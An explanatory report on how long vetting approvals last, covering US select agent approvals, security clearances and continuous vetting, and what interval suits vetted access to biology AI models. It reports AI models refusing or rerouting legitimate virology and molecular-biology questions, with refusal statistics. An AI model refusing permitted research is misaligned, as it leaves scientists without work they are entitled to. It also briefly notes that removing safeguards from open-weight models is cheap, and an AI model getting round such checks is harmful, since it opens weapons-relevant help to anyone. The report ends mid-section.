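# How long vetting approvals and licences last, and what interval would suit access to hazardous scientific AI

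## What a validity period does

People need permission to use some dangerous things, including pathogens, state secrets, prescription drugs, weapons technology and, more recently, certain AI models for biology. An agency or company checks each applicant and grants or refuses approval. The validity period is the longest time anyone may rely on that approval before renewing it. Four established systems handle validity periods quite differently: US pathogen rules, security clearances, professional licences and export licences. Developers of AI models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon now have to choose a period too.

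Suppose an agency approves a university virologist to work with a dangerous virus. In month 4 she leaves for a biotechnology company. In month 10 she drops the project described in her application and starts another. In month 20 a grand jury indicts her for a fraud punishable by several years in prison. Her file was accurate at approval, but it now lists the wrong employer and project and omits the indictment. How soon the agency learns of these changes depends on its means of detecting them.

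### How the approver finds out

When a fixed expiry date is the only trigger for a review, the approver learns nothing new about the researcher until she applies for renewal near the end of the validity period. Renewal is a fresh decision on the existing approval. The researcher states where she works and on what, and someone searches the criminal records again.

An event report is a notice that the holder or the institution must send when a relevant change happens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* requires one when a laboratory ends someone's access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law lists as severe threats to human, animal or plant health. The laboratory must notify the government immediately and give its reasons. An event report can arrive within a day, but only if somebody knows of the change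 and is willing to report it.

Continuous vetting consists of automated record checks that run between decisions and raise an alert when something relevant appears. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs such checks on people with security clearances. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, computers pull data from criminal, terrorism and financial databases and from public records, and staff judge whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators and adjudicators gather the facts. The agency may then work with the person to mitigate the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. A 2017 White House order, *Amending the Civil Service Rules, Executive Order 13488, and Executive Order 13467*, defined continuous vetting more broadly, as reviewing a person's background "at any time", and used a separate term, continuous evaluation, for the process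 built on automated checks. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of timing, because permission to review someone at any time doesn't determine when a review happens. Both differ from periodic reinvestigation, in which investigators repeat the background investigation at a fixed interval.

The table shows when the approver would learn of each change in the virologist's case with a validity period of 12 or 24 months, assuming no processing delays.

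| Change | Expiry after 12 months | Expiry after 24 months | Event report | Continuous vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employer, month 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 4, if the university reports her departure | Probably never |
| New project, month 10 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 10, if she or her employer sees it as reportable | Never |
| Indictment, month 20 | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 20, if she reports it against her own interest | Soon after the court record reaches a database |

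Halving the validity period reveals the new employer and the new project a year earlier. It doesn't reveal the indictment any sooner, because a renewal falls in month 24 either way. If the grand jury had acted in month 11, the shorter period would have revealed the indictment a year earlier too. Continuous vetting detects the indictment quickly but misses the new project, since no criminal or financial database records what a scientist is working on. Event reports cover all three changes in principle, but they are least reliable when the holder has most to lose. The company may not know that its new virologist faces charges, and if the court has sealed the indictment, she may not know either.

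Staleness is the time during which a disqualifying change has happened but the approver does not know of it. The indictment produces four months of staleness with either period. The move to a new employer produces staleness only if the agency's approval was limited to the university, in which case the staleness begins in month 4. The rate of disqualifying change, λ (lambda), is the share of approved people who become ineligible in a year. If 5 of 1,000 approved virologists lose their eligibility in a year, λ is 0.5 percent.

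Requiring everyone to renew every month would reduce staleness, but it would increase the renewal burden, meaning the money, time, delay and lost work that renewal imposes on holders, institutions and approvers. The other 995 virologists would bear this burden too.

### Expiry and revocation

An approval with a validity period lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, even if the agency has learned nothing new about the holder. To end an approval earlier, the agency has to decide to revoke it, and it can only do so if it has the relevant information. If it has not heard that a holder has been indicted, for example, it cannot act on the indictment, and her approval stays in force. Expiry also removes approvals that people have stopped using, such as that of a virologist who has moved into management and whose records will never set off an alert. At renewal the holder has to show that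 she still qualifies, whereas the agency has to find a ground for revocation.

A validity period may be a maximum or a guarantee, which are easy to confuse because both put a date on the approval. The period for select agents is expressly a maximum. The same section of the Code of Federal Regulations lists grounds on which officials must revoke an approval early and others on which they may, including that revocation is necessary to protect public health and safety. The virologist's indictment is one of the grounds that require revocation. Under the U.S. Code, anyone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison is a "restricted person", who may not lawfully possess a select agent. Her right to handle the virus therefore ends in month 20, whatever date is on her approval. If the agency does not know about the indictment, her approval will still look valid even though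 she may no longer lawfully possess the virus.

Under a guaranteed period, access would last until the set date unless the holder did something wrong. A laboratory planning a two-year experiment would want that guarantee, but the approver would lose the power to respond to events unrelated to the holder. One such event occurred on June 12, 2026, when, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled access for all users.

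### Vetted AI access

Vetted AI access is the use of AI models with fewer safety restrictions, granted after the provider checks the user or institution. Providers offer it to life scientists because the restrictions on public models get in the way of legitimate work. The information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine, as Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A model that refuses whatever an attacker could use will therefore turn away many virologists. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, which left it unfit for professional research or drug development, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a researcher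 writing at bede.im (2026) asked six models how a chemical treatment selectively breaks open mammalian cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and the other five answered. That test used a single prompt, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The program offers vetted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons. Anthropic releases one model under two names, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is open only to participants in Anthropic's trusted access programmes. Providers also aim to support defence against biological threats. OpenAI's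 *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give an advantage to the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to these threats.

The importance of vetting varies by model. OpenAI trained one version of its biology model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names trusted access as the primary safeguard, although the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon. An out-of-date approval matters more there than it would for a model that refuses most of the same questions anyway. Vetting also has limits. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra places managed access within a wider strategy that includes gene synthesis screening, early detection of misuse, and response. Her team found that removing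 the safeguards from capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, was cheap and fairly trivial. Someone who loses vetted access, or never had it, may be able to use one of those models instead.

### What an approval rests on

An approval may depend on up to six kinds of fact: the holder's identity, disqualifying history, competence, affiliation and purpose, and the hazard of whatever the approval covers. These facts change at very different speeds, but a single validity period has to cover them all.

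Identity hardly changes, even over ten years. The risk is that someone else uses the virologist's badge or password, which no renewal form will uncover.

Disqualifying history changes rarely and abruptly. An indictment or a conviction has a date and normally leaves an official record, so automated checks suit it well. For select agents, the FBI checks this history in the security risk assessment (SRA), a records check that a person must pass before the government approves access. The history can also change back, as when a court dismisses a charge and the person is no longer under indictment.

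Competence changes slowly, and a skill that fades from disuse produces nothing that a colleague would think to report or a computer could search for. The Code of Federal Regulations requires everyone with access to select agents to have appropriate education, training or experience, and checking that they are still competent means testing them or looking at their recent work.

A person's affiliation can change overnight, and the employer knows immediately. When the virologist left the university in month 4, she also left behind its locked laboratory, its biosafety committee and the colleagues who would have noticed odd behaviour. The company's arrangements may be better or worse, but they were not considered in the original decision.

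The holder's purpose changes more easily than the other facts about them. A project's aims can change within weeks without anybody signing anything, and the researcher may sincerely regard the new experiment as a continuation of the old one. A pathogen regulator sees little of this between inspections, but an AI provider can see more because the work passes through its own systems. OpenAI therefore seeks to monitor for material changes in the approved use case or user population.

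The hazard of what an approval covers can change while the holder does nothing. A virus in a freezer will be much the same next year, although the government may revise its list or scientists may learn something new about the virus. An AI service can change within months under the same approval. In a September 2026 update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI promised all eligible organisations continued access to the latest Rosalind models. On October 30 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that the eligibility requirements had not changed since version 5.5.

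GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6 percent in medicinal chemistry on OpenAI's own tests, up from 28.9 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also treats the new model as critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and a review of a biology laboratory might barely consider that hazard. The new model did refuse more questions in a test of biological risk knowledge, 9.4 percent against 1.8 percent for its predecessor. Even so, an organisation that OpenAI approved in June could be using a substantially different model by November on the basis of the June review.

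### Person, institution and transaction

An approver can approve a person, an institution or a transaction, and the virologist's access depends on which it chooses. A personal approval, like a doctor's licence, can remain valid when she moves to the new company in month 4. An institutional approval stays with the university, which should remove her from its list of users, and she keeps access only if the company has its own approval. A transaction approval covers one shipment or one project. If the agency had approved only the project in her application, the approval would not cover the one she began in month 10, even if nothing else about her had changed.

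An approval's scope is the set of materials, models, projects or transactions it permits. Approvers can narrow the scope without changing the validity period. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological questions AI models refuse, recommends opening some restricted material to verified scientists with institutional oversight, but keeping restrictions on content about high-consequence select agents even for these scientists.

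Many systems require more than one kind of approval. Under the select agent rules, the laboratory must register and each individual must hold an approval. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous biological data for training AI in secure research environments, whose operators would approve researchers and institutions and bind both by contract to public-interest projects. AI providers differ in what they approve. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application that an authorised person makes on behalf of an organisation. In a grant programme for rare disease research, Anthropic said it might exempt particular projects from its biology filters. For its subscription plan for scientists, which gives no access to its most restricted models, Anthropic verifies a principal investigator, who can then add the other members of the laboratory.

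Who or what is approved also determines which changes the approver learns about. If an AI provider has approved only the biotechnology company, its record is still accurate in month 20, because the company and its mission haven't changed. The provider will hear of the virologist's indictment only if the company learns of it and passes it on.

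## Three-year approvals for work with select agents

A scientist who wants to work with a select agent in the United States generally needs government approval, which lasts at most three years. Until 2012 the limit was five years. Select agents include the Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax and the toxin ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which covers threats to human health, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which covers threats to animals and plants, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which handles these approvals. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment (SRA) of the scientist, and then CDC or USDA decides whether to approve them.

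### From request to approval

Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may give access to select agents only to people whom it judges to have a legitimate need to handle them. Each laboratory has a responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the next steps. The official requests approval through the programme's online system, which generates an identifying number for a new applicant. The applicant enters this number on form FD-961 and completes the form, which both of them sign. The form and a set of fingerprints go directly to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. If the form goes to CDC or USDA by mistake, they return it to the laboratory, which delays the check. A name or date of birth that differs from the online record can also delay it.

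The FBI then searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a restricted person, whom the agencies must turn down. The table lists the categories of restricted person and how many people the FBI placed in each during 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year.

| Category of restricted person | People identified in 2024 |
|---|---|
| In the United States illegally or unlawfully | 7 |
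| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful user of a controlled substance | 3 |
| Adjudicated as a "mental defective" (the statutory term) or committed to a mental institution | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| Fugitive from justice | 0 |
| National of a country that the US government has found to support terrorism repeatedly (permanent residents excepted), or someone acting for such a country | 0 |
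| Dishonourably discharged from the armed services | 0 |
| Member of a terrorist organisation, or someone acting for one | 0 |

The FBI can find only what appears in a database it can search. A person who uses illegal drugs but has never come to the attention of the police may have no record. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) identified two other gaps. The panel, drawn from 15 government departments, agencies and offices, wanted the FBI group to have authority to search the mental health records in the national database for background checks, to identify ineligible people more reliably. It also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether it could obtain criminal records on foreign nationals comparable to those it held on US citizens.

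Beyond the fixed categories, the Code of Federal Regulations allows CDC and USDA to refuse or revoke approval if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of a terrorism offence, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. Anyone they refuse has 180 days to appeal but remains restricted during the appeal. Four of the 18 people in the table appealed, and none succeeded.

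The requirement doesn't apply only to scientists, because the regulations define access as having a select agent or being able to get hold of one. A cleaner with a key to a room where select agents are kept in an unlocked freezer would need approval, unless an approved colleague escorted the cleaner or the laboratory added another lock. The agencies can speed up an SRA for good cause, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher.

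### The laboratory's registration

The laboratory's registration, rather than the personal approval, records what the holder is working on, and it also lasts at most three years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* limits each certificate of registration to one physical location, specific agents and specific activities. The responsible official must have a security risk assessment (SRA), and so must the owners of a private laboratory. Public universities and government bodies are exempt from the checks on the institution and its owners, but their responsible officials still need an SRA.

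A laboratory must obtain an amendment to its registration before it changes its activities. When the virologist from the earlier example switches projects in month 10, she doesn't need a new SRA, but her laboratory may need an amendment. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments and 21 renewals of registration. Of the amendments, 794 added, modified or removed work objectives or their supporting documents. Most updates about the purpose of the work therefore reach the agencies without an approval having to expire, provided the laboratory recognises that a change requires an amendment.

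The programme inspects laboratories to check what they report. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. Inspectors typically review each laboratory comprehensively every three years, before the agencies decide whether to renew its registration.

### Renewal

The online system notifies the responsible official 180, 90, 60 and 45 days before a personal approval expires. During the last 90 days, the researcher emails a new FD-961 form to the FBI, which repeats the records check. She doesn't normally need to resubmit fingerprints, but the FBI may ask for them. CDC or USDA then updates her approval.

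She has little to do for the renewal herself, but the laboratory has good reason to start early. If her approval expires before the agencies renew it, she can no longer lawfully handle the virus, and an experiment that depends on her may have to stop. The second SRA is also as narrow as the first. It can uncover a conviction since the last search, but it won't show whether her technique has deteriorated or whether her colleagues have become worried about her.

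Someone whose access a laboratory has terminated cannot use this shorter process to return. The programme removes the paperwork and fingerprints from the old SRA, so the person has to submit a new form and fingerprints. If the university terminated the virologist's access when she left for the biotechnology company in month 4, she would need a complete new check. A job change can therefore bring a records search forward by years without changing the validity period.

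### What happens between renewals

The Federal Select Agent Program says that when a laboratory reports ending someone's access, the termination takes effect as soon as the programme receives the notice, even if staff have not yet processed it. The laboratory must also make sure the person can no longer reach the agents, which may mean collecting keys, changing locks or disabling passwords.

CDC and USDA can cancel an approval at any time if they receive new information relevant to the SRA. But the programme's instructions on renewal do not mention a routine search for such information during the three years. Suppose the company obtains a new approval for the virologist in month 6. It could run until month 42, and her form for the next records check would normally go in during the last three months. An investigator or her employer might tell the agencies about her indictment in month 20,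 but otherwise they would probably not discover it until that renewal.

Older reporting rules focused on the materials. The 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations required people with approval to report lost keys and passwords, suspicious persons or activities, missing or released agents, and signs of tampering with inventory records, but the list did not include their own arrest or indictment.

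An approved person can also work at a second institution without another SRA. She asks her responsible official to have the government share her approved status with the host institution for a specified period, and the host adds her to its registration. If her home institution terminates her access, its responsible official must immediately notify the host's responsible official. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 access approvals, because some had approval at more than one institution. This arrangement avoids repeated checks, but two institutions may be relying on the same out-of-date SRA.

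### Monitoring people who work with Tier 1 agents

For the most dangerous select agents, the government also requires laboratories to monitor their own staff. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a category called Tier 1 for the agents that present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy. Tier 1 includes the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum neurotoxin. A laboratory with any Tier 1 agent must assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. At the end of 2024, this requirement applied to 119 of the 230 registered laboratories.

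Suitability covers much more than the FBI's records. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, whose advice contributed to the 2012 rule, wanted people with access to be reliable, trustworthy, emotionally stable and free of conflicting allegiances. It recommended that laboratories with Tier 1 agents set up a system for staff to report concerns about themselves or colleagues. Staff would need training on what to report and protection from reprisal, and anyone under suspicion would need a chance to respond. The panel also advised periodically rechecking facts that can change, such as credit and criminal records.

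This kind of monitoring can detect a change that leaves no official record. If the virologist began making threats, her colleagues could report her the same day, whereas the FBI might find nothing at her next renewal. But the quality of monitoring depends heavily on the laboratory, because CDC allowed each institution to develop its own procedures to meet the requirements. Colleagues may also hesitate to report a friend or a senior scientist. The panel was cautious about using psychological tests to make up for these weaknesses. It wanted evidence that a behavioural assessment worked for this purpose before the government put one into regulations or guidance.

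### Why the limit fell from five years to three

The U.S. Code requires laboratories to resubmit the names of people with access at least once every five years. The 2005 regulations used the full five years, but the agencies were free to choose a shorter period.

Bruce Ivins, the Army anthrax researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, died in 2008. Five months later, in January 2009, President George W. Bush ordered a review of security at laboratories that held select agents. The review's working group recommended shortening the period between SRAs to three years for everyone with access. The agencies began processing SRAs on a three-year basis on June 1, 2011. That October they proposed adding the three-year limit to the regulations, and the change took effect in December 2012.

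CDC said it made the change to more quickly find people who had become restricted since their last check. A person indicted soon after approval could go almost five years before the next scheduled search under a five-year period, compared with almost three years under a three-year period.

Commenters on the proposal objected mainly to the workload. Some argued that more frequent checks would add work for researchers, institutions, the programme and the FBI, and that nobody would compensate the scientists and institutions trying to develop countermeasures against biological threats. Another commenter doubted that law enforcement could handle the additional investigations, and another worried that approvals would arrive late and disrupt people's work.

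The agencies kept the three-year limit. They replied that the FBI's input had persuaded them of the security benefit, and that they had noticed no increase in administrative burden since June 2011. Nobody in the regulated community had reported one, and the agencies concluded that the change would not increase the burden on registered laboratories.

That evidence was weaker than it sounds. If the agencies had only begun issuing three-year approvals in June 2011, the first would not have expired until June 2014, so the extra renewals could not have shown up by the time the comment period closed in January 2012 or the agencies published the final rule in October 2012. Some extra work might have come sooner if the agencies had also shortened existing approvals, but they did not say in their reply whether they had.

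A shorter approval period would probably mean more work. Renewing approvals for the 8,902 people who held them at the end of 2024 would require about 1,780 checks a year if spread evenly over five years, and about 2,970, or two thirds more, if spread over three. The real increase would be smaller, because some people leave before either deadline.

These sums are small for a programme meant to keep anthrax and smallpox out of the wrong hands, but they are only the number of checks multiplied by a standard price. If a late approval kept a researcher out of the laboratory for a month, the calculation would include the cost of that month only if the $240 already allowed for it. One commenter had raised this kind of delay.

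The benefit is also hard to assess because, in explaining the change, CDC did not estimate how many newly restricted people the extra checks would find, or how much sooner. It described the benefits of the whole rule as a lower likelihood of accidental or intentional release. Without an estimate for the SRA change, the number of extra checks needed to find one restricted person is unknown. In the example above, the shorter period adds about 1,190 checks a year. If these identified ten people who would otherwise have kept their access for longer, that would be about 119 checks per person found, compared with about 1,190 if they identified only one.

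The agencies could have been more selective. In 2010 the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel recommended that the FBI check foreign nationals against terrorism and immigration databases whenever new records appeared, for as long as they had access. This recurrent vetting, as the panel called it, is a form of continuous vetting. The panel also wanted SRAs on foreign nationals more often than every five years, as resources permitted. The 2012 rule instead shortened the period for everyone, including US citizens, for whom an immigration check would find nothing.

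### How many restricted people the checks find

The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including first approvals, renewals and approvals at additional institutions. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, or about one for every 234 approvals. It had identified between 10 and 30 a year from 2015 to 2023.

Some of the 18 may have become ineligible while they held an approval, but the annual report does not separate existing holders from first-time applicants. The difference matters a great deal for the choice of interval. Only cases where someone became restricted after an earlier approval are evidence of what renewal adds, because a first-time applicant with an old conviction would fail the initial check whether approvals lasted one year or ten.

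The count may also miss some people who lose their eligibility. A laboratory that hears of an employee's arrest can end the employee's access itself, and the FBI may then never need to classify the person as restricted. Someone who expects to fail the next check may leave before renewal. So the 18 cases do not directly measure λ, the rate of disqualifying change, even though they come from the programme's own checks.

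Seven of the 18 people were restricted because they were in the United States illegally or unlawfully, and six because they had a conviction. Government agencies normally record both, so an automated search could in principle find a change soon after it happened. Unlawful drug use, the reason for three more restrictions, is less likely to be recorded when it happens. A shorter validity period would help in those cases only if a record had appeared by the next search.

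The totals also suggest that many approvals end before the three-year limit. With 9,225 approvals in force and 4,210 granted in a year, the average approval would last about 2.2 years if the total stayed steady. Short visits to second institutions and early renewals probably explain part of this, and people leaving their jobs probably explains much of the rest. The three-year limit most affects staff who stay at one laboratory, because they don't go through the new check that changing employers can trigger.

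### A longer interval for radioactive material

The interval seems to be much longer for people who work with high-risk radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules, in Part 37 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, appear to require a reinvestigation only every ten years for people with unescorted access to the most dangerous quantities. If so, a hospital technician with access to a powerful radiation source could go more than three times as long between scheduled checks as a technician with access to anthrax bacteria.

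The theft of a radioactive source is easier to notice, because staff can count sources and detect them with instruments, whereas a thief could grow more of a bacterium from a sample too small for anyone to miss. That might justify a longer interval between checks on people who work with radioactive sources. But easier detection affects how quickly a laboratory would discover a theft, and is no reason to think that a hospital technician is less likely to be indicted, or to become dangerous, in the years between checks.

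## Security clearances and the end of periodic reinvestigation

The US government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances at fixed intervals of up to fifteen years. It almost completely ended this practice in June 2026. It now relies on automated record checks, reports from clearance holders and their colleagues, and a questionnaire that every holder completes every five years.

A security clearance is a decision that someone may have access to classified information. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a leak could do. The Defense Department (now the Department of War) had about 3.6 million clearance holders when it finished enrolling them in continuous vetting, as Vergun reported in *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. That is roughly 400 times the number of people with select agent approval at the end of 2024.

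### The old cycle

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets the interval for periodic reinvestigations at five years for Top Secret clearances, ten for Secret and fifteen for Confidential. These intervals are still in the statute, although agencies have largely stopped carrying out the reinvestigations.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a Top Secret reinvestigation began with the clearance holder completing Standard Form 86, the government's questionnaire for national security positions. Investigators then verified every job since the last investigation and tried to interview supervisors or coworkers wherever the holder had worked for six months or more. They also spoke to two neighbours, any spouse the holder had divorced since then, and two character references, at least one of whom they had to find themselves. They searched federal records, local criminal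 records, credit reports and court records of divorces and bankruptcies. Agencies could also ask the Treasury to search for large currency transactions and foreign bank accounts. Finally, a trained interviewer questioned the holder.

A clearance investigator, unlike the FBI in its repeat check for select agents, could learn from a neighbour or former husband about heavy drinking or unexplained money that had never appeared in a database. But unless something prompted an earlier investigation, nobody would interview these people again for five years.

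### How continuous vetting works

Continuous vetting is central to Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. The interagency Performance Accountability Council runs the reform, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) write the rules.

The process starts with enrolment. Under ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued in July 2024, an agency enrols a person once it has made and recorded a favourable decision. The enrolment lasts as long as the person works for that agency. If someone works for two agencies at once, only one enrols them, to avoid duplicate checks, and that agency must tell the other about any alert. When the person leaves government work, the agency must end the enrolment.

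The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, introduced the record checks in stages. The first stage, 1.25, covered criminal and terrorism records. Stage 1.5 was to add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, according to Vergun, and officials were still discussing whether stage 2.0 should include social media. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) put the national security workforce at stage 1.5. The council expects to reach stage 2.0 in fiscal year 2028, if a delayed computer system is ready.

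In continuous vetting, DCSA receives some alerts automatically and runs other checks at set intervals. One of the fastest sources is Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an agency when an enrolled person's criminal record changes. In February 2026, DCSA began extending it from a pilot group to the wider population of contractors (DCSA, 2026). ODNI and OPM didn't fix one frequency for all checks, and put the detailed requirements in separate investigative standards. How soon DCSA hears of an event therefore depends on when someone enters it in a database and when DCSA next receives or searches that data. An arrest may show up the next day, but an unpaid debt won't appear until the creditor reports it.

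If the system finds something relevant, it raises an alert, and staff check that the alert is valid. In one case that Vergun described, DCSA received an alert on July 31 about an arrest warrant for attempted murder and felony assault over an incident the day before. DCSA validated the alert immediately and told the person's security manager and the police. The police arrested the suspect, who lost access to classified information. Heather Green, who oversaw this work at DCSA, said the next reinvestigation would have been five and a half years later. DCSA chose this case to show the system working, and five and a half years is the longest delay the alert could have prevented, because the employer might well have learned much sooner that an employee was wanted for attempted murder.

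The Department of Homeland Security classed 92 percent of its alerts in a recent quarter as low risk and took an average of 13 days to review them, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). Agencies also have to evaluate information from their own staff and records, such as a failed drug test, a disciplinary action or a court order to deduct money from someone's wages.

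The agency then decides whether the alert needs further investigation. ODNI and OPM specify which kinds of information require it, and only an authorised investigative service may do the work. The Performance Accountability Council says agencies now use the few remaining national security reinvestigations mainly to resolve significant issues that continuous vetting has raised. An investigator may therefore still interview a clearance holder's colleagues, but because of a specific concern rather than because five years have passed. The number of these follow-up cases pending at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

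Finally, the agency decides whether the person is still eligible, using the same principles as for the original decision. It can attach conditions to the clearance, suspend it or revoke it, and the holder can challenge an unfavourable decision. If the person works for two agencies, only the one that enrolled them can change their overall eligibility, but the other can cut off access to its own classified information. An alert that suggests an imminent and serious threat requires immediate action.

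An alert can disrupt someone's career before anyone reaches a decision. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' security officers in resolving alerts. DCSA said it was collecting more information on how it manages alerts and had struggled to contact some of the people concerned. Under the old cycle, a company could at least predict when an employee's next investigation was due.

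### What holders and colleagues must report

Clearance holders must report many changes themselves, normally within three business days. ODNI and OPM list an arrest or criminal charge, illegal drug use, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, a new address, a change in relationship status and many kinds of foreign contact. Holders must also report a hospital admission for a mental health condition. Before unofficial foreign travel, they must generally submit an itinerary and get approval. If an emergency prevents this, they must tell a supervisor before departure and report the trip in full within five business days of returning.

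Everyone who works for the executive branch must also report worrying signs in others, such as unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, criminal conduct or an unwillingness to follow security rules. These reports partly replace the old interviews, in which an investigator asked coworkers directly what they had noticed. Coworkers now have to decide for themselves that something is serious enough to report.

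Automated checks probably make self-reporting more reliable for events that leave a record. Someone who expects the FBI to notify DCSA of an arrest has little to gain by hiding it. Green also offered a reason to come forward early, saying that holders who report a problem, such as financial trouble, will most likely get some help with it. But a concealed meeting with a foreign official, or occasional drug use, may leave no record for automated checks to find. The old reinvestigation had a better chance of uncovering such things, though still not a good one if the holder's friends and neighbours didn't know about them.

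Suppose the virologist from the earlier example also has a Secret clearance for defence research. When she is indicted in month 20, she must report it within three business days, and a records check may reveal it even if she doesn't. Her move to the biotechnology company in month 4 would prompt a separate process called transfer of trust, which applies whenever a contractor changes employers and still needs a clearance. Her new project in month 10 would prompt nothing unless it required a higher level of clearance or involved something else she had to report, such as a foreign business partner.

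### The transition in figures

By January 2025 the government had enrolled the whole national security workforce in continuous vetting, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025). In March 2026 OPM told agencies to eliminate periodic reinvestigations in line with federal policy. Its memo, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026), argued that continuous vetting lets agencies identify risk "in near real-time instead of once every 5 years." DCSA issued guidance in April that ended reinvestigations for contractors in national security positions, and announced the change publicly on May 19 (DCSA, 2026).

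At the end of June, DCSA retired its reinvestigation products, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It is still completing reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of 99 percent. The table gives the council's figures for the last four quarters of that period.

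| Quarter | Reinvestigations scheduled | Share enrolled in continuous vetting, all groups | Share enrolled, non-sensitive public trust staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,364 | 72% | 27% |
| October to December 2025 | 337 | 74% | 34% |
| January to March 2026 | 100 | 74% | 35% |
| April to June 2026 | 73 | 78% | 54% |

The 22 percent still outside the system are mainly staff without clearances. Non-sensitive public trust staff hold jobs in which misconduct could damage public confidence but would not affect national security. Agencies were supposed to enroll all of them by September 30, 2025. The council now expects most of the work to be complete by the end of 2026, and it doesn't plan to offer continuous vetting for low-risk jobs until the last quarter of fiscal year 2027.

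Some of the expected rise in the share of public trust staff enrolled may come from a smaller total rather than from agencies enrolling more people. After cuts to the federal workforce, the council asked agencies to count these staff again, and it expects a lower number.

Enrolment also doesn't guarantee that the checks are running. In 2025 the head of DCSA confirmed that the agency was not continuously vetting all the public trust staff whom agencies had enrolled, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A lack of alerts wouldn't reveal this failure, because a person whose records aren't being checked generates no alerts, and neither does a person with nothing to find.

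The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor," the second-lowest of five ratings, used for goals that are well short of their targets or deadlines. It blamed delays in improving continuous vetting. In the same report, under the goal of eliminating waste, it called the end of periodic reinvestigations a victory. The government has thus already saved money by ending the old system, while the full version of its replacement is still about two years away. This gap is less worrying for clearance holders because they already undergo the stage 1.5 checks, but they have lost their scheduled interviews before stage 2.0 is ready.

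There is little independent evidence on whether the reform has made the government safer. GAO surveyed 45 federal agencies, and about 51 percent said their ability to manage risk had at least somewhat improved, while 9 percent said it had declined somewhat. Contractors were less positive, with an estimated 22 percent reporting an improvement and 45 percent no change. But these questions were about managing risk while bringing in new staff, and continuous vetting mostly affects people who already have access. The agencies also named access to real-time information about personnel as the reform's main benefit. This is more relevant to continuous vetting, but it is the agencies' opinion rather than a count of threats detected sooner.

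### What is still periodic

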